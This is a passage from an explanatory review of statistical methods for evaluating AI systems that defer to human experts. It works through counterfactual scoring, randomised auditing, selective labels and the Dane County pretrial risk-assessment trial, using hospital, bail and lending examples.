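With either flexible method, the doubly robust intervals missed the true value at their nominal rate. With the super learner, they were half as wide as the inverse-probability intervals, a gain that would otherwise take about four times as much data. The plug-in intervals were very narrow and usually missed the true value. Despite their name, the doubly robust intervals in the top row missed it every time, because straight lines fit both the pattern of abstentions and the pattern of scores badly.

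The chance of seeing an answer also matters. When the researchers lowered ε below 0.2 in this simulation, the doubly robust intervals began to miss the true value too often, but 0.2 is not a general minimum.

They also made three comparisons on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. They used the Brier score, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the right class. Because they had the models, they could calculate the true differences.

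| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fixed confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same model, two different random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Two models, same kind of random rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true value, the third only barely. The first result is surprising because fixed thresholds violate positivity. Choe and colleagues explain that the two versions happened to abstain on similar images and to have similar average scores on them, 0.604 and 0.576, so the unobserved scores made little difference to the comparison. An evaluator can't count on such similarity. The hospital's Systems A and B have identical records under a fixed threshold, so any method would estimate the same counterfactual score for both, although the true scores are 88 and 92 percent.

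### Two scores that disagree

The metric determines whether good hidden answers count for or against a classifier. Choe and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, each tested on 100 cases, 50 easy and 50 hard. Both answer all the easy cases correctly and abstain on 40 of the hard ones. Classifier A is right on 80 percent of hard cases and classifier B on 60 percent.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
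|---|---|---|
| Right on the 50 easy cases | 50 | 50 |
| Right on the 10 hard cases it answers | 8 | 6 |
| Would be right on the 40 it withholds | 32 | 24 |
| Counterfactual score | (50 + 8 + 32)/100 = 0.90 | (50 + 6 + 24)/100 = 0.80 |
| Quality score | (50 + 8 + 8)/100 = 0.66 | (50 + 6 + 16)/100 = 0.72 |

Condessa and colleagues' quality score, which gives credit for withholding a wrong answer, ranks B first because B withholds 16 wrong answers and A withholds only 8, even though A is at least as accurate on every kind of case. A hospital that might have to rely on the model when no radiologist is available should use the counterfactual score and choose A. The quality score is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a given model abstains on the right cases.

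For deferring systems, Choe and colleagues suggest a variant that scores each deferred case as the expert's score minus the model's. For the hospital's current system, this gives 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.79. The result is hard to interpret because it adds an accuracy to an effect. Managers will find the second term, 0.03, easier to use because it is the system's gain over the model.

### Recording an answer and acting on it

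Palomba and colleagues reject this approach for deferring systems, calling the assumption of random abstention "impractical" and, in an appendix, "impractical/unethical", because systems do not defer cases to experts at random. The criticism has some force against the mathematical set-up of Choe and colleagues. An answer becomes visible there when the classifier gives it instead of abstaining, so applying the set-up literally would mean randomly choosing some of the hardest cases for the model to decide. Choe and colleagues defend its practicality partly by citing research in which random abstention improved performance on unfamiliar data or helped a classifier to satisfy a fairness constraint. This defence is weak in a hospital, because a patient with a difficult X-ray would want the better reader.

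But their policy proposal doesn't require random deferral. They suggest that regulators require vendors to reveal the model's answer to evaluators in at least an agreed share of the cases where it abstains. The radiologist can still decide every deferred case, with the model's answer kept on file. No patient's diagnosis changes, so the ethical objection to random deferral doesn't apply to random disclosure.

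Recording is enough whenever consulting one party does not change the other's answer or the true outcome. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, with the analogy that a forecast does not affect the weather.

Random disclosure is unnecessary if the model's owner is willing to record and share all its answers. Partial disclosure is a compromise for vendors who want to protect a proprietary model, and it makes the estimates less precise. With 40 of the 200 hidden answers, the hospital would estimate the model's accuracy on deferred images as 60 percent, give or take 15 points. The estimated effect of deferring would be 15 points, give or take about 16, so the hospital could not quite rule out that deferring made no difference. At a disclosure rate of 5 percent, the hospital would see about ten answers, and the margin of error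 on the model's accuracy would grow to 30 points.

The hospital should also draw the sample itself, after the vendor has stored its answers. A vendor that chose which answers to reveal, or knew in advance which ones the hospital would check, could make its model look better than it is.

### Auditing the cases the model keeps

A hospital that used to rely on doctors can also find out how they would have done on the 800 X-rays the model kept. It can do this by sending a random sample of those images to the radiologist.

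Suppose it sends 40 of the 800, and she reads 36 correctly. Her accuracy on the kept images is 90 percent, give or take about 9 points. She also read 150 of the 200 deferred images correctly, so her estimated accuracy working alone is (720 + 150)/1,000 = 87 percent. The system's gain over the expert alone is 4 points, give or take about 7. The audit rules out the very large gains that the records alone would allow, but it doesn't show that the system is better than the radiologist. Narrowing the margin on the kept images to 4 points would take about 220 readings.

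This kind of audit doesn't send any patient to a worse reader, because the radiologist's reading is additional. When she disagrees with the model, the hospital can investigate before treating the patient, as long as it scores the model on its original answer. She should read the image before seeing the model's answer. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which covers AI-assisted decisions generally, recommends full reviews of a random fraction of cases and warns that showing people the AI's reasoning first can anchor their judgement.

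Rounding matters when a hospital audits only a few images a day. Auditing 5 percent of 50 kept X-rays a day requires 2.5 audits, and always rounding down would leave the hospital below 5 percent. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) rounds at random instead, so the hospital would audit either two or three images each day, with equal probability.

Auditors may prefer to look where they expect errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) aims to use the AI's confidence to review as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape review below a target. Auditors can concentrate on doubtful cases and still measure accuracy if every case has some chance of selection and the analyst weights the results. Suppose the hospital audits 30 images from the model's 400 least confident answers and 10 from its 400 most confident, and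 the radiologist is right on 24 of the 30 and all of the 10. Her raw accuracy is 34/40 = 85 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the kept images gives ½ × 80 + ½ × 100 = 90 percent.

The doubly robust formula combines the weights with a fitted prediction of the scores. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the resulting estimate is unbiased even if the prediction is wrong, as long as the evaluator fixes the audit probabilities beforehand and makes the random draws independently. The paper recommends random auditing as the default for evaluators with a budget for human reviewers, with a panel of AI judges as a secondary check.

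When an audit runs for months, managers may be tempted to check the figures every week and stop when they seem convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals then miss the true value too often. Choe and colleagues adapt their estimator to confidence sequences, which allow for repeated checks but are somewhat wider.

### Judging a new deferral rule from old logs

Random assignment can also show how a deferral rule would perform before anyone adopts it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Suppose a system has assigned cases partly at random and logged the probabilities. For each case, the log holds the party that decided (*G*), whether the result was correct (*T*) and the probability *p*(*G* | *x*) with which the case went to that party. The estimated accuracy of a new rule *g*′ is

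*Â*(*g*′) = (1/*n*) × Σ *Tᵢ* × [*Gᵢ* = *g*′(*xᵢ*)] / *p*(*Gᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

where the bracket is 1 if the case went where the new rule would have sent it and 0 if it did not. Cases that went elsewhere drop out, and the weights make the remaining ones stand in for them.

The hospital could use random assignment to test whether to lower its threshold from 0.60 to 0.50. The two rules differ only on images that score between those values, so it would need to randomise only those images. Suppose 800 of 10,000 X-rays fall in that range, and a coin toss sends 400 to the radiologist and 400 to the model. The radiologist reads 348 correctly and the model reads 340 correctly. On the other 9,200 images, the system gets 8,420 right under either rule.

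| Rule | Estimated correct readings | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Defer from 0.60 | 8,420 + 2 × 340 = 9,100 | 91.00% |
| Defer from 0.50 | 8,420 + 2 × 348 = 9,116 | 91.16% |

This estimate doesn't depend on the radiologist's accuracy following a straight line, as an extrapolation from the old threshold would. But the difference of 0.16 points has a margin of error of about 0.4, and the hospital would need nearly 60,000 X-rays to distinguish a gain that small from zero. The coin toss is also easier to defend here than among the hardest images, because the hospital doesn't know whether the radiologist or the model reads these images better. The hospital wouldn't need the coin toss if it had the resources for both to read all 800.

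The formula fails wherever the new rule would do something the old system never did. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) identifies this as a positivity violation. The paper adds that systems that only advise pose a further complication, because people may not follow the advice, and whether they do depends partly on how well they think the model performs.

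The assignment probabilities also affect precision. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the rule under study picks among the ten most rewarding actions. Choosing all actions equally often when gathering data can produce very inaccurate estimates in small samples, because few of the logged choices match the rule. A system with one expert has only two options, so if a fair coin decides between them, about half of the randomised cases will not match the rule and will be discarded.

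Research on human-AI teams has already used logged decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021) trained an algorithm together with a rule for routing cases between it and humans, using logs that showed the reward only for the action taken. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) also learned both the algorithm and the routing rule from historical human decisions. In medicine, *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* estimates the value of a treatment rule in two parts. For patients who get a recommendation from the rule, it uses inverse probability weighting or a doubly robust method on held-out data. For patients the rule defers to doctors, it uses their actual outcomes, assuming doctors would treat them as before.

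Such records rarely come from random assignment, so analysts have to estimate the assignment probabilities. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that analysts generally can't determine these probabilities from the data if people acted on unrecorded information.

### When recording isn't enough

Sometimes the only way to learn what an alternative would have achieved is to try it. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, may choose different later actions after a reviewer corrects an earlier one. Recording what the reviewer would have said therefore doesn't show how the task would have ended with the correction.

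*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore randomised the intervention. In a simulated shop, a customer-service agent proposed actions such as looking up or cancelling an order. A coin toss decided whether each action went ahead or first went to a reviewer, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The reviewer was a stronger AI model, so the experiment doesn't measure human experts, but the design would work with them.

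Because the researchers knew the probabilities, they could use the doubly robust formula to estimate the effect of one review while later reviews remained random. Judging a complete rule, such as "review every cancellation", is harder because if a task involves ten coin tosses, only one run in 1,024 will match any particular sequence of reviews. Sawarni and colleagues instead fitted a model of how the effect of a review depends on the situation, which requires the form of that dependence to be specified correctly.

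They checked the approach by also running nine review rules directly, 456 times each, with one of their two agents. They estimated from a single set of 2,280 randomised runs that each rule did better than never reviewing, and the direct runs gave the same result. For eight of the nine rules, the direct estimate fell inside the interval calculated from the randomised runs. This is encouraging, but both sets of estimates were uncertain, and the agents were small models working on established benchmarks.

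Evaluators can also use the logs to look for where review is most useful. In a second test environment, a simulated phone, reviewing actions that involved times and calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points, with an interval of −0.2 to 3.8. Reviewing only timestamp construction raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). With 49 groups of actions and no correction for multiple comparisons, two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if review never helped. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat such results as candidates for a new trial with the comparisons specified in advance.

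## When the decision determines whether the true outcome is seen

Every estimate so far depends on knowing which answer was correct. In the running example, the hospital eventually learned the true finding for all 1,000 X-rays. In many other settings, the outcome is seen only after one of the two decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would offend before trial only if a judge releases him. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital may learn whether a shadow on a lung is a tumour only if a doctor takes a biopsy. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* notes that employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

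Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The label is the true outcome, and the people whose decisions are being evaluated select which cases get one, so the labeled cases are not a random sample.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company on small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that the loan officer approved, the company could use repayment data to check whether the borrower defaulted as predicted. When the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused, the company had no repayment data because the loan was never made.

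### Accuracy on the labelled cases

Suppose the hospital uses its X-rays to find lung tumours, and takes a biopsy only if the final reading reports a suspicious shadow. Assume biopsies are always right. The system makes the same number of correct readings as before, but the hospital can't see the figures marked with an asterisk.

| | 800 kept by the model | 200 deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reported suspicious, so biopsied | 60 | 100 |
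| Of these, reading right | 40 (67%) | 70 (70%) |
| Reported clear, so not biopsied | 740 | 100 |
| Of these, reading right* | 720 (97%) | 80 (80%) |
| All readings right* | 760 (95%) | 150 (75%) |

The system is right on 91 percent of all patients but on only 69 percent of those it sends for biopsy (110 of 160). The labelled cases include every false alarm but none of the 40 missed tumours. In bail, the opposite kind of error is missing, because the court sees the offences that follow release but not which people it detained needlessly. A judge could therefore look more accurate on the labelled cases just by detaining more people.

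Deferral affects which patients have labels. Half of the deferred patients have them, compared with 7.5 percent of the others, so deferred patients account for most of the labels despite being only a fifth of all patients. On the labelled cases, the radiologist looks slightly more accurate than the model, although the radiologist's true accuracy is 75 percent and the model's is 95 percent.

Logging the model's answers doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the model would have been right on 40 of the 100 deferred patients who had a biopsy and on 80 of the 100 who did not. The effect is then 70 − 40 = 30 points among the labelled cases and 80 − 80 = 0 among the unlabelled ones. The true effect across all deferred patients is 15 points, half of what the hospital would calculate from the labelled cases.

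Missing labels can also make the system itself perform worse. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates decisions like those at a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker takes the case further. Restricting the training labels in this way lowered the performance of every method that learned from outcomes. Performance fell especially sharply for a baseline labelled "Madras", apparently the learning-to-defer method of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel.

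### Outcomes under a stated decision

Some records contain an outcome for everyone, but it may not be the outcome needed to evaluate the tool. A defendant jailed until trial will probably have no new arrests. If an evaluator counted him as harmless, a prediction that he was dangerous would look wrong. The evaluator should judge the tool on what the defendant would have done if released.

Let *D* be 1 if the judge detains a defendant and 0 if the judge releases him. *Y*(0) is 1 if the defendant would offend after release and 0 if he would not. Evaluating against *Y*(0) means using the outcome under one specified decision, here release. Detention is a mistake when *Y*(0) = 0, and release is a mistake when *Y*(0) = 1.

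*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. Its method and several later ones assume that past decisions were unconfounded given the recorded features, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. Released defendants can then stand in for detained ones with the same features, and an evaluator can use the weighting and doubly robust formulas from the previous section, with release in place of disclosure. The assumption fails when a judge relies on information missing from the data, such as how threatening a defendant seems in court. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results, and narrowing that range requires further assumptions.

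Positivity, the assumption that every case could have received a label, is also a problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because cases that people find easy to rule out never get a label. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy has no repayment data for those applicants.

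In a deferring system, the model and the expert tend to violate different assumptions. The model's fixed rule leaves whole groups of cases without labels, while experts often base their decisions on information missing from the data.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which takes advantage of the fact that some judges release more people than others. It requires cases to reach the judges at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that the most lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 180 offended, and a stricter judge released 700 of 1,000, of whom 110 offended. An evaluator can compare an algorithm with the stricter judge in three steps:

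1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Remove the 200 whom the algorithm rates as the riskiest, leaving 700.
3. Count the offenders among those 700 and divide by all 1,000 defendants.

If 80 of the 700 offended, the failure rate is 8 percent, compared with 11 percent for the stricter judge at the same release rate. The evaluator doesn't have to guess what any detained person would have done, and it doesn't matter if the judges relied on unrecorded information.

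The method can't show what would happen at release rates above the lenient judge's 90 percent. The 8 percent failure rate also reflects the judge and algorithm together, because the lenient judge had already detained 100 people. Working alone at the same release rate, the algorithm might have released 40 of those 100 and detained 40 others instead. If 72 of the other 660 people it released offended, its failure rate would be between 7.2 and 11.2 percent, depending on how many of the 40 would have offended, which nobody observed. The algorithm's apparent 3-point advantage over the stricter judge could therefore be a slight disadvantage.

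In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) also used differences between judges to study bail. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues reported that judges appeared to respond to "noise" as if it were signal. They concluded that machine learning could be valuable, but that this would require, among other things, unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

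### The difference between two randomised groups

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, do not need to recover the missing outcomes. They randomise whether the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and measure only the difference between the two groups of cases, or arms. Each defendant belongs to one of four categories.

| | Would not offend if released | Would offend if released |
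|---|---|---|
| Released | Correct release | False negative |
| Detained | False positive | Correct detention |

The court can count the correct releases and the false negatives among the defendants it released. It also knows how many people it detained, but not how many of those detentions were false positives.

Let π be the share of all defendants who would offend if released. Each of them is either a false negative or a correct detention, so, with everything measured as a share of all cases,

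correct detentions = π − false negatives.

Everyone in detention is either a correct detention or a false positive. Therefore

false positives = detention rate − correct detentions = detention rate − π + false negatives.

The court doesn't know π, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. Subtracting one arm from the other removes it:

change in false positives = change in detention rate + change in false negatives.

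Suppose each arm has 100 defendants. Without the AI, the judge detains 30, and 14 of the 70 released offend. With the AI, the judge detains 28, and 13 of the 72 released offend. The number released without offending therefore rises from 56 to 59. Both arms contain the same number of people who would not offend if released, so three fewer of them are detained with the AI. False positives thus fall by 2 + 1 = 3 percentage points, and total errors, which also include people who offend after release, fall by 4.

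The error rates themselves remain unknown, because they depend on π.

| Would offend if released (π) | False positives, without and with AI | All errors, without and with AI | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% and 21% | 38% and 34% | −4 points |
| 30% | 14% and 11% | 28% and 24% | −4 points |
| 40% | 4% and 1% | 18% and 14% | −4 points |

The data are consistent with an error rate of anything from 17 to 44 percent without the AI, but the AI lowers it by 4 points in every case. (One line of the derivation in the 2025 paper has the sign of the change in false positives reversed, but the theorem that follows is correct.)

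The two kinds of error need not count equally. Let ℓ be the harm of a needless detention divided by the harm of an offence after release. The change in total harm is the change in false negatives plus ℓ times the change in false positives. Here that is −1 − 3ℓ, so the AI reduces harm at any ℓ. If offending had instead risen from 14 to 15 percent, false negatives would have risen by 1 point and false positives would have fallen by 1. The AI would then be worthwhile only if a needless detention were worse than an offence.

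D'Amour shows that this measure combines two figures that practitioners already use, the release rate (or acceptance rate) and the share of all cases that end in failure. The new form makes the trade-off explicit through ℓ. In lending, defaults mostly hurt the lender and wrongful refusals mostly hurt applicants, so the choice of ℓ also determines how much weight each side's losses get.

The calculation needs only a score for each case. With ℓ = 1, a case scores +1 if the defendant was released and offended, −1 if he was released and did not offend, and 0 if he was detained. The average score is 0.14 − 0.56 = −0.42 without the AI and 0.13 − 0.59 = −0.46 with it, and the difference is the 4-point fall in errors. Estimating this difference to within 4 points either way would take about 2,500 cases in each arm.

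### What the comparison assumes

The main requirement is that the AI affect outcomes only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of a judge who tells a defendant about the algorithm's recommendation. If knowing the recommendation changes how the defendant behaves after release, *Y*(0) differs between the two arms and π doesn't cancel.

Access to the AI must also be random or, in an observational study, as good as random among cases with the same recorded features. Observational studies also require positivity. One case's assignment must not affect the decision in another. For example, a judge who learned from the AI's recommendations and used that knowledge in cases without them would make the two arms more alike.

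The judge's decisions, however, need not be random or explainable from the data. Judges can rely on a defendant's manner, a lawyer's argument or anything else that nobody wrote down. This is a major advantage over methods that require past decisions to be unconfounded.

The method treats bail as the correct decision for anyone who would offend if released, including people who would offend even if the judge imposed bail. Separating these people from those whose offences bail would prevent requires knowing both potential outcomes, which takes stronger assumptions.

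### The pretrial trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court appearance, the judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

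Here the stated decision is whether to give a signature bond or cash bail, not whether to release someone from jail. Some people given cash bail pay it and go free, and some given signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked to hold them. A "false positive" is someone who received cash bail but would not have offended if given a signature bond.

The published analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 percent of those enrolled. The researchers present it as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final result.

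| | Judge without PSA (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Only the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, so it had some influence. But they imposed cash bail at almost the same rate as judges who didn't see it, 25.6 percent compared with 25.2 percent. By the formula above, the change in false positives must be within half a point of the change in false negatives. The PSA could have noticeably reduced errors only by leading judges to set cash bail for different people.

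The researchers found that the misclassification rate was essentially the same with and without the PSA, and none of the differences was statistically significant, either overall or by sex or race. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), found the same for missed court dates and new violent crime. The researchers call the estimates relatively precise. However, without adjustment for defendants' characteristics, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on the change in misclassification for new crimes, so the PSA could still have a modest benefit or do modest harm.

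Judges in Dane County can also impose monitoring, drug testing or stay-away orders, which the analysis leaves out. If the PSA led judges to attach different conditions to signature bonds, it could have affected defendants' behaviour without changing the recorded decision, which would bias the estimate.

### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

No arm of the trial used the PSA alone to decide bail. Researchers can calculate its recommendation for every case, but they can observe what happened under a signature bond only if the judge chose one. In the arm without the PSA, the judge set cash bail for 89 people (9.4% of the arm) for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond. If none of them would have offended on a signature bond, the PSA was right and the judge wrong in all 89 cases. If all of them would have offended, the judge was right and the PSA wrong. The difference between the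 two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide (2 × 9.4).

The second arm narrows this range, but researchers can't add the two arms together because they don't know which people the judge would have released in both. Suppose an algorithm would release 64 percent of people. The table shows the share of all cases in each arm where the algorithm would release the person and the judge did.

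| | Offended | Did not offend | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm without the AI | 8% | 46% | 10% |
| Arm with the AI | 10% | 45% | 9% |
| Best of both | 10% | 46% | 8% |

Because assignment is random, both arms represent the same population. At least 10 percent of that population must therefore be people the algorithm would release who would offend, and at least 46 percent must be people it would release who would not. The two arms together leave 8 percent unknown, less than either arm alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are the tightest possible without further assumptions, and they use defendants' characteristics to narrow them.

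Wide bounds can still settle a question. In the first arm, the PSA was harsher than the judge on 195 people, and their outcomes on a signature bond are known. If 150 of them did not offend, the judge avoided 150 false positives that the PSA would have made. The judge made at most 89 false positives that the PSA would have avoided. The PSA alone would then produce at least 61 more false positives than the judge, or 6.5 percent of cases.

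The actual analysis led to the same kind of conclusion. Following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The researchers describe the PSA as less accurate than the judge. But for new crimes, the judge was clearly better overall only if one unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one new crime after a signature bond. The result was ambiguous when the two were weighted equally, and no relative weight between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the PSA.

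In the 2024 version, the judge was clearly better than the PSA on new violent crime at any weight of 0.35 or more. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because violent crime followed in only 5 percent of cases. By this measure most cash bail is unnecessary, whether the judge orders it or the PSA recommends it, and giving everyone a signature bond would probably have produced fewer errors than either.

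The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it for a decision. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This test demonstrates the method, but it used only one prompt and an older model, so it reveals little about what current models could do.

### From advice to deferral

The derivation doesn't depend on who made each decision, so one arm can be experts working alone and the other a deferring system in which a model decides some cases. The evaluator compares the final decisions of the two arms.

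The hospital's calculation is even simpler because a biopsy follows a positive reading. Both arms contain the same number of tumours on average, so each additional tumour found means one fewer missed. The figures below are per 1,000 patients.

| | Expert alone | Deferring system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 188 | 160 | −28 |
| Tumours found | 104 | 110 | +6 |
| False alarms | 84 | 50 | −34 |
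| Tumours missed | unknown | unknown | −6 |

The deferring system makes 34 + 6 = 40 fewer errors, a gain of 4 points over the expert alone. This matches the gain in the original example, but the hospital no longer needs to know how many patients have tumours. With 1,000 patients in each arm, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points.

The main assumption becomes harder to satisfy when a model takes over some decisions. Unlike a biopsy result, a borrower's repayment might depend on who made the decision. A loan officer may give advice that helps the customer repay, and software may take a minute to approve a loan that an officer would have considered for a week. A court might also refuse to allow an experiment in which a model makes real decisions. In the Dane County design, a human made every decision, which D'Amour considers an advantage.

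If the hospital runs the deferral rule in both arms, it can make the same comparison separately for the cases the rule keeps and the cases it defers. For the kept cases, the difference between the arms shows how the model compares with the expert. For the deferred cases, an expert decides in both arms, so a difference unlikely to be due to chance would suggest that working within the system has changed how the experts decide.

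The trial doesn't measure the effect on the deferred, because no arm has the model deciding those cases. But a hospital that logs the model's answers can bound this effect, even without a trial. When the model and the radiologist agree, the effect is zero whatever the truth is. They disagree on 70 of the 200 deferred patients. Biopsies on 60 of those show that the radiologist was right on 45 and the model on 15. The radiologist cleared the other 10, whom the model would have sent for biopsy. The radiologist's net advantage is 20 cases if the model was right about all 10 and 40 if it was wrong about all of them, so the effect is between 10 and 20 points. The true value of 15 is inside this range, and the 30 points calculated from labelled patients alone is well outside it.

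Researchers can also use bounds like these to choose a deferral rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared rules that follow the PSA in some cases and leave the rest to the judge, and chose the one with the best result under the least favourable assumptions about the unseen outcomes. Their best rule for new crimes followed the PSA only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime were relatively high and the PSA also flagged a risk of violence. Compared with leaving every decision to the judge, this rule lowered the worst-case error rate by 0.4 points.

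## When experts act on information missing from the data

In the Dane County trial, judges could use unrecorded information without biasing the results, because the researchers had randomised who saw the algorithm's advice. Most records come from ordinary work, without randomisation. A loan officer may have visited the applicant at home, and a doctor may know how a patient lives, but the data contain only the application form or the medical chart.

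When experts know things that are missing from the data, there is good reason to defer to them. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, argue that even the best possible model trained on the records sometimes cannot replace such experts. Their use of this knowledge also makes the records misleading. In Gao and Yin's example, restated here in terms of benefit, all the patients have identical records but belong to two equally large groups, which the doctor can partly tell apart but the model cannot.

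| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if treated | 2 | 0 |
| Benefit if untreated | 0 | 1 |
| Share the doctor treats | 80% | 20% |

Four-fifths of the patients the doctor treated came from Group 1, so the treated patients gained 1.6 on average. An analyst who assumed they were typical would expect the same gain from treating everyone, and would replace the doctor with a model that does so. The average benefit across all patients would then fall from 1.2 to 1.0.

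Information missing from the data can be a reason to defer to an expert only if the expert sees it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the expert sees from those the expert doesn't, such as fluctuating operating costs that disturb airline ticket prices. Both kinds can distort the records.

### Who chooses the cases

A deferral rule that uses only recorded features doesn't create this kind of confounding. It sends all X-rays with the same features to the same party, so what the radiologist knows about a patient can't affect which images she receives. Her knowledge may make her readings more accurate, and the evaluation should include that gain.

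The problem arises when experts choose their own cases. Suppose 200 X-rays look alike to the model, but 100 come from patients with old lung scars that the radiologist remembers and nobody recorded. The model would read 50 of the scarred patients' images correctly and 90 of the others. If the radiologist takes 80 of the scarred patients and 20 of the others, the model is right on 82 of the 100 images left to it but would have been right on only 58 of the 100 she takes. Using 82 percent to estimate the model's accuracy on her images would understate her contribution by 24 percentage points.

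Logging the model's answers on her images removes the need for a stand-in, but when experts chose a treatment or refused a loan, the log can't show what would have happened if they had decided differently.

### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who can't rule out hidden confounding can still ask how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose a lender granted 70 percent of applications and 10 percent of those borrowers defaulted. The loan officers had unrecorded reasons for some refusals, so the refused applicants would probably have defaulted more often. The lender is considering lending to everyone, which it can afford if no more than 13 percent default.

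1. Choose a limit on how far the unseen cases may differ from the seen ones. Here, assume that refused applicants would default at between one and Γ times the rate of borrowers with the same recorded features.
2. Calculate the bounds. If Γ is 3, between 10 and 30 percent of refused applicants would default. The overall rate is then at least 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 percent and at most 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 percent.
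3. Find the limit at which the conclusion flips. The highest possible rate is 7 + 3Γ percent, which reaches 13 percent when Γ is 2.

The lender can therefore be sure it can afford the plan only if refused applicants are at most twice as risky as similar borrowers. The data can't show whether this is true, but loan officers may have an opinion. Without an assumed limit on how much riskier refused applicants are, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent.

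*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* applies this reasoning separately to applicants with each set of features *x*. If μ(*x*) is the default rate among borrowers, *r(x)* the share refused and δ(*x*) the difference between the refused applicants' rate and the borrowers', the overall rate is

μ(*x*) + *r(x)* × δ(*x*),

and limits on δ(*x*) give bounds on the rate. Other data can sometimes supply the limits. Suppose that 20 percent of the refused applicants defaulted on a credit card, and that card and loan defaults agree for 90 percent of borrowers. If they would agree equally often for refused applicants, the missing loan default rate can differ from 20 percent by at most 10 points, which gives the range of 10 to 30 percent used above. Random assignment of applications to officers also helps. If the most lenient officer grants 90 percent of applications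 and 11 percent of those borrowers default, the overall rate must be between 9.9 and 19.9 percent.

The paper applies its method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third became loans, partly because some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere. The researchers tested a credit score trained only on the loans that went ahead. Assuming no hidden confounding, its mean squared error was 24 percent higher for applicants below the median income than for those above it (0.169 compared with 0.136). The bounds for the two groups overlap only if unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, so weaker hidden confounding could not account for the whole disparity.

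Both errors are puzzlingly high, though. Only 2 percent of funded loans defaulted within the five months studied, so predicting 2 percent for everyone would give an error of about 0.02. The example is therefore more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring the score's error. Confounding could also change decisions about individual applicants. If the bank funded only the safest third, switching to a score that allows for confounding by a factor of 2 would change the decision on 10.1 percent of applications.

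### Limits on decisions instead of outcomes

Many methods limit how much hidden information could have affected the expert's decision. The most common is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. Let *e(x)* be the chance of treatment given the recorded features, and *e(x, u)* the chance given the hidden information *u* as well. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [*e(x, u)*/(1 − *e(x, u)*)] / [*e(x)*/(1 − *e(x)*)] ≤ Λ,

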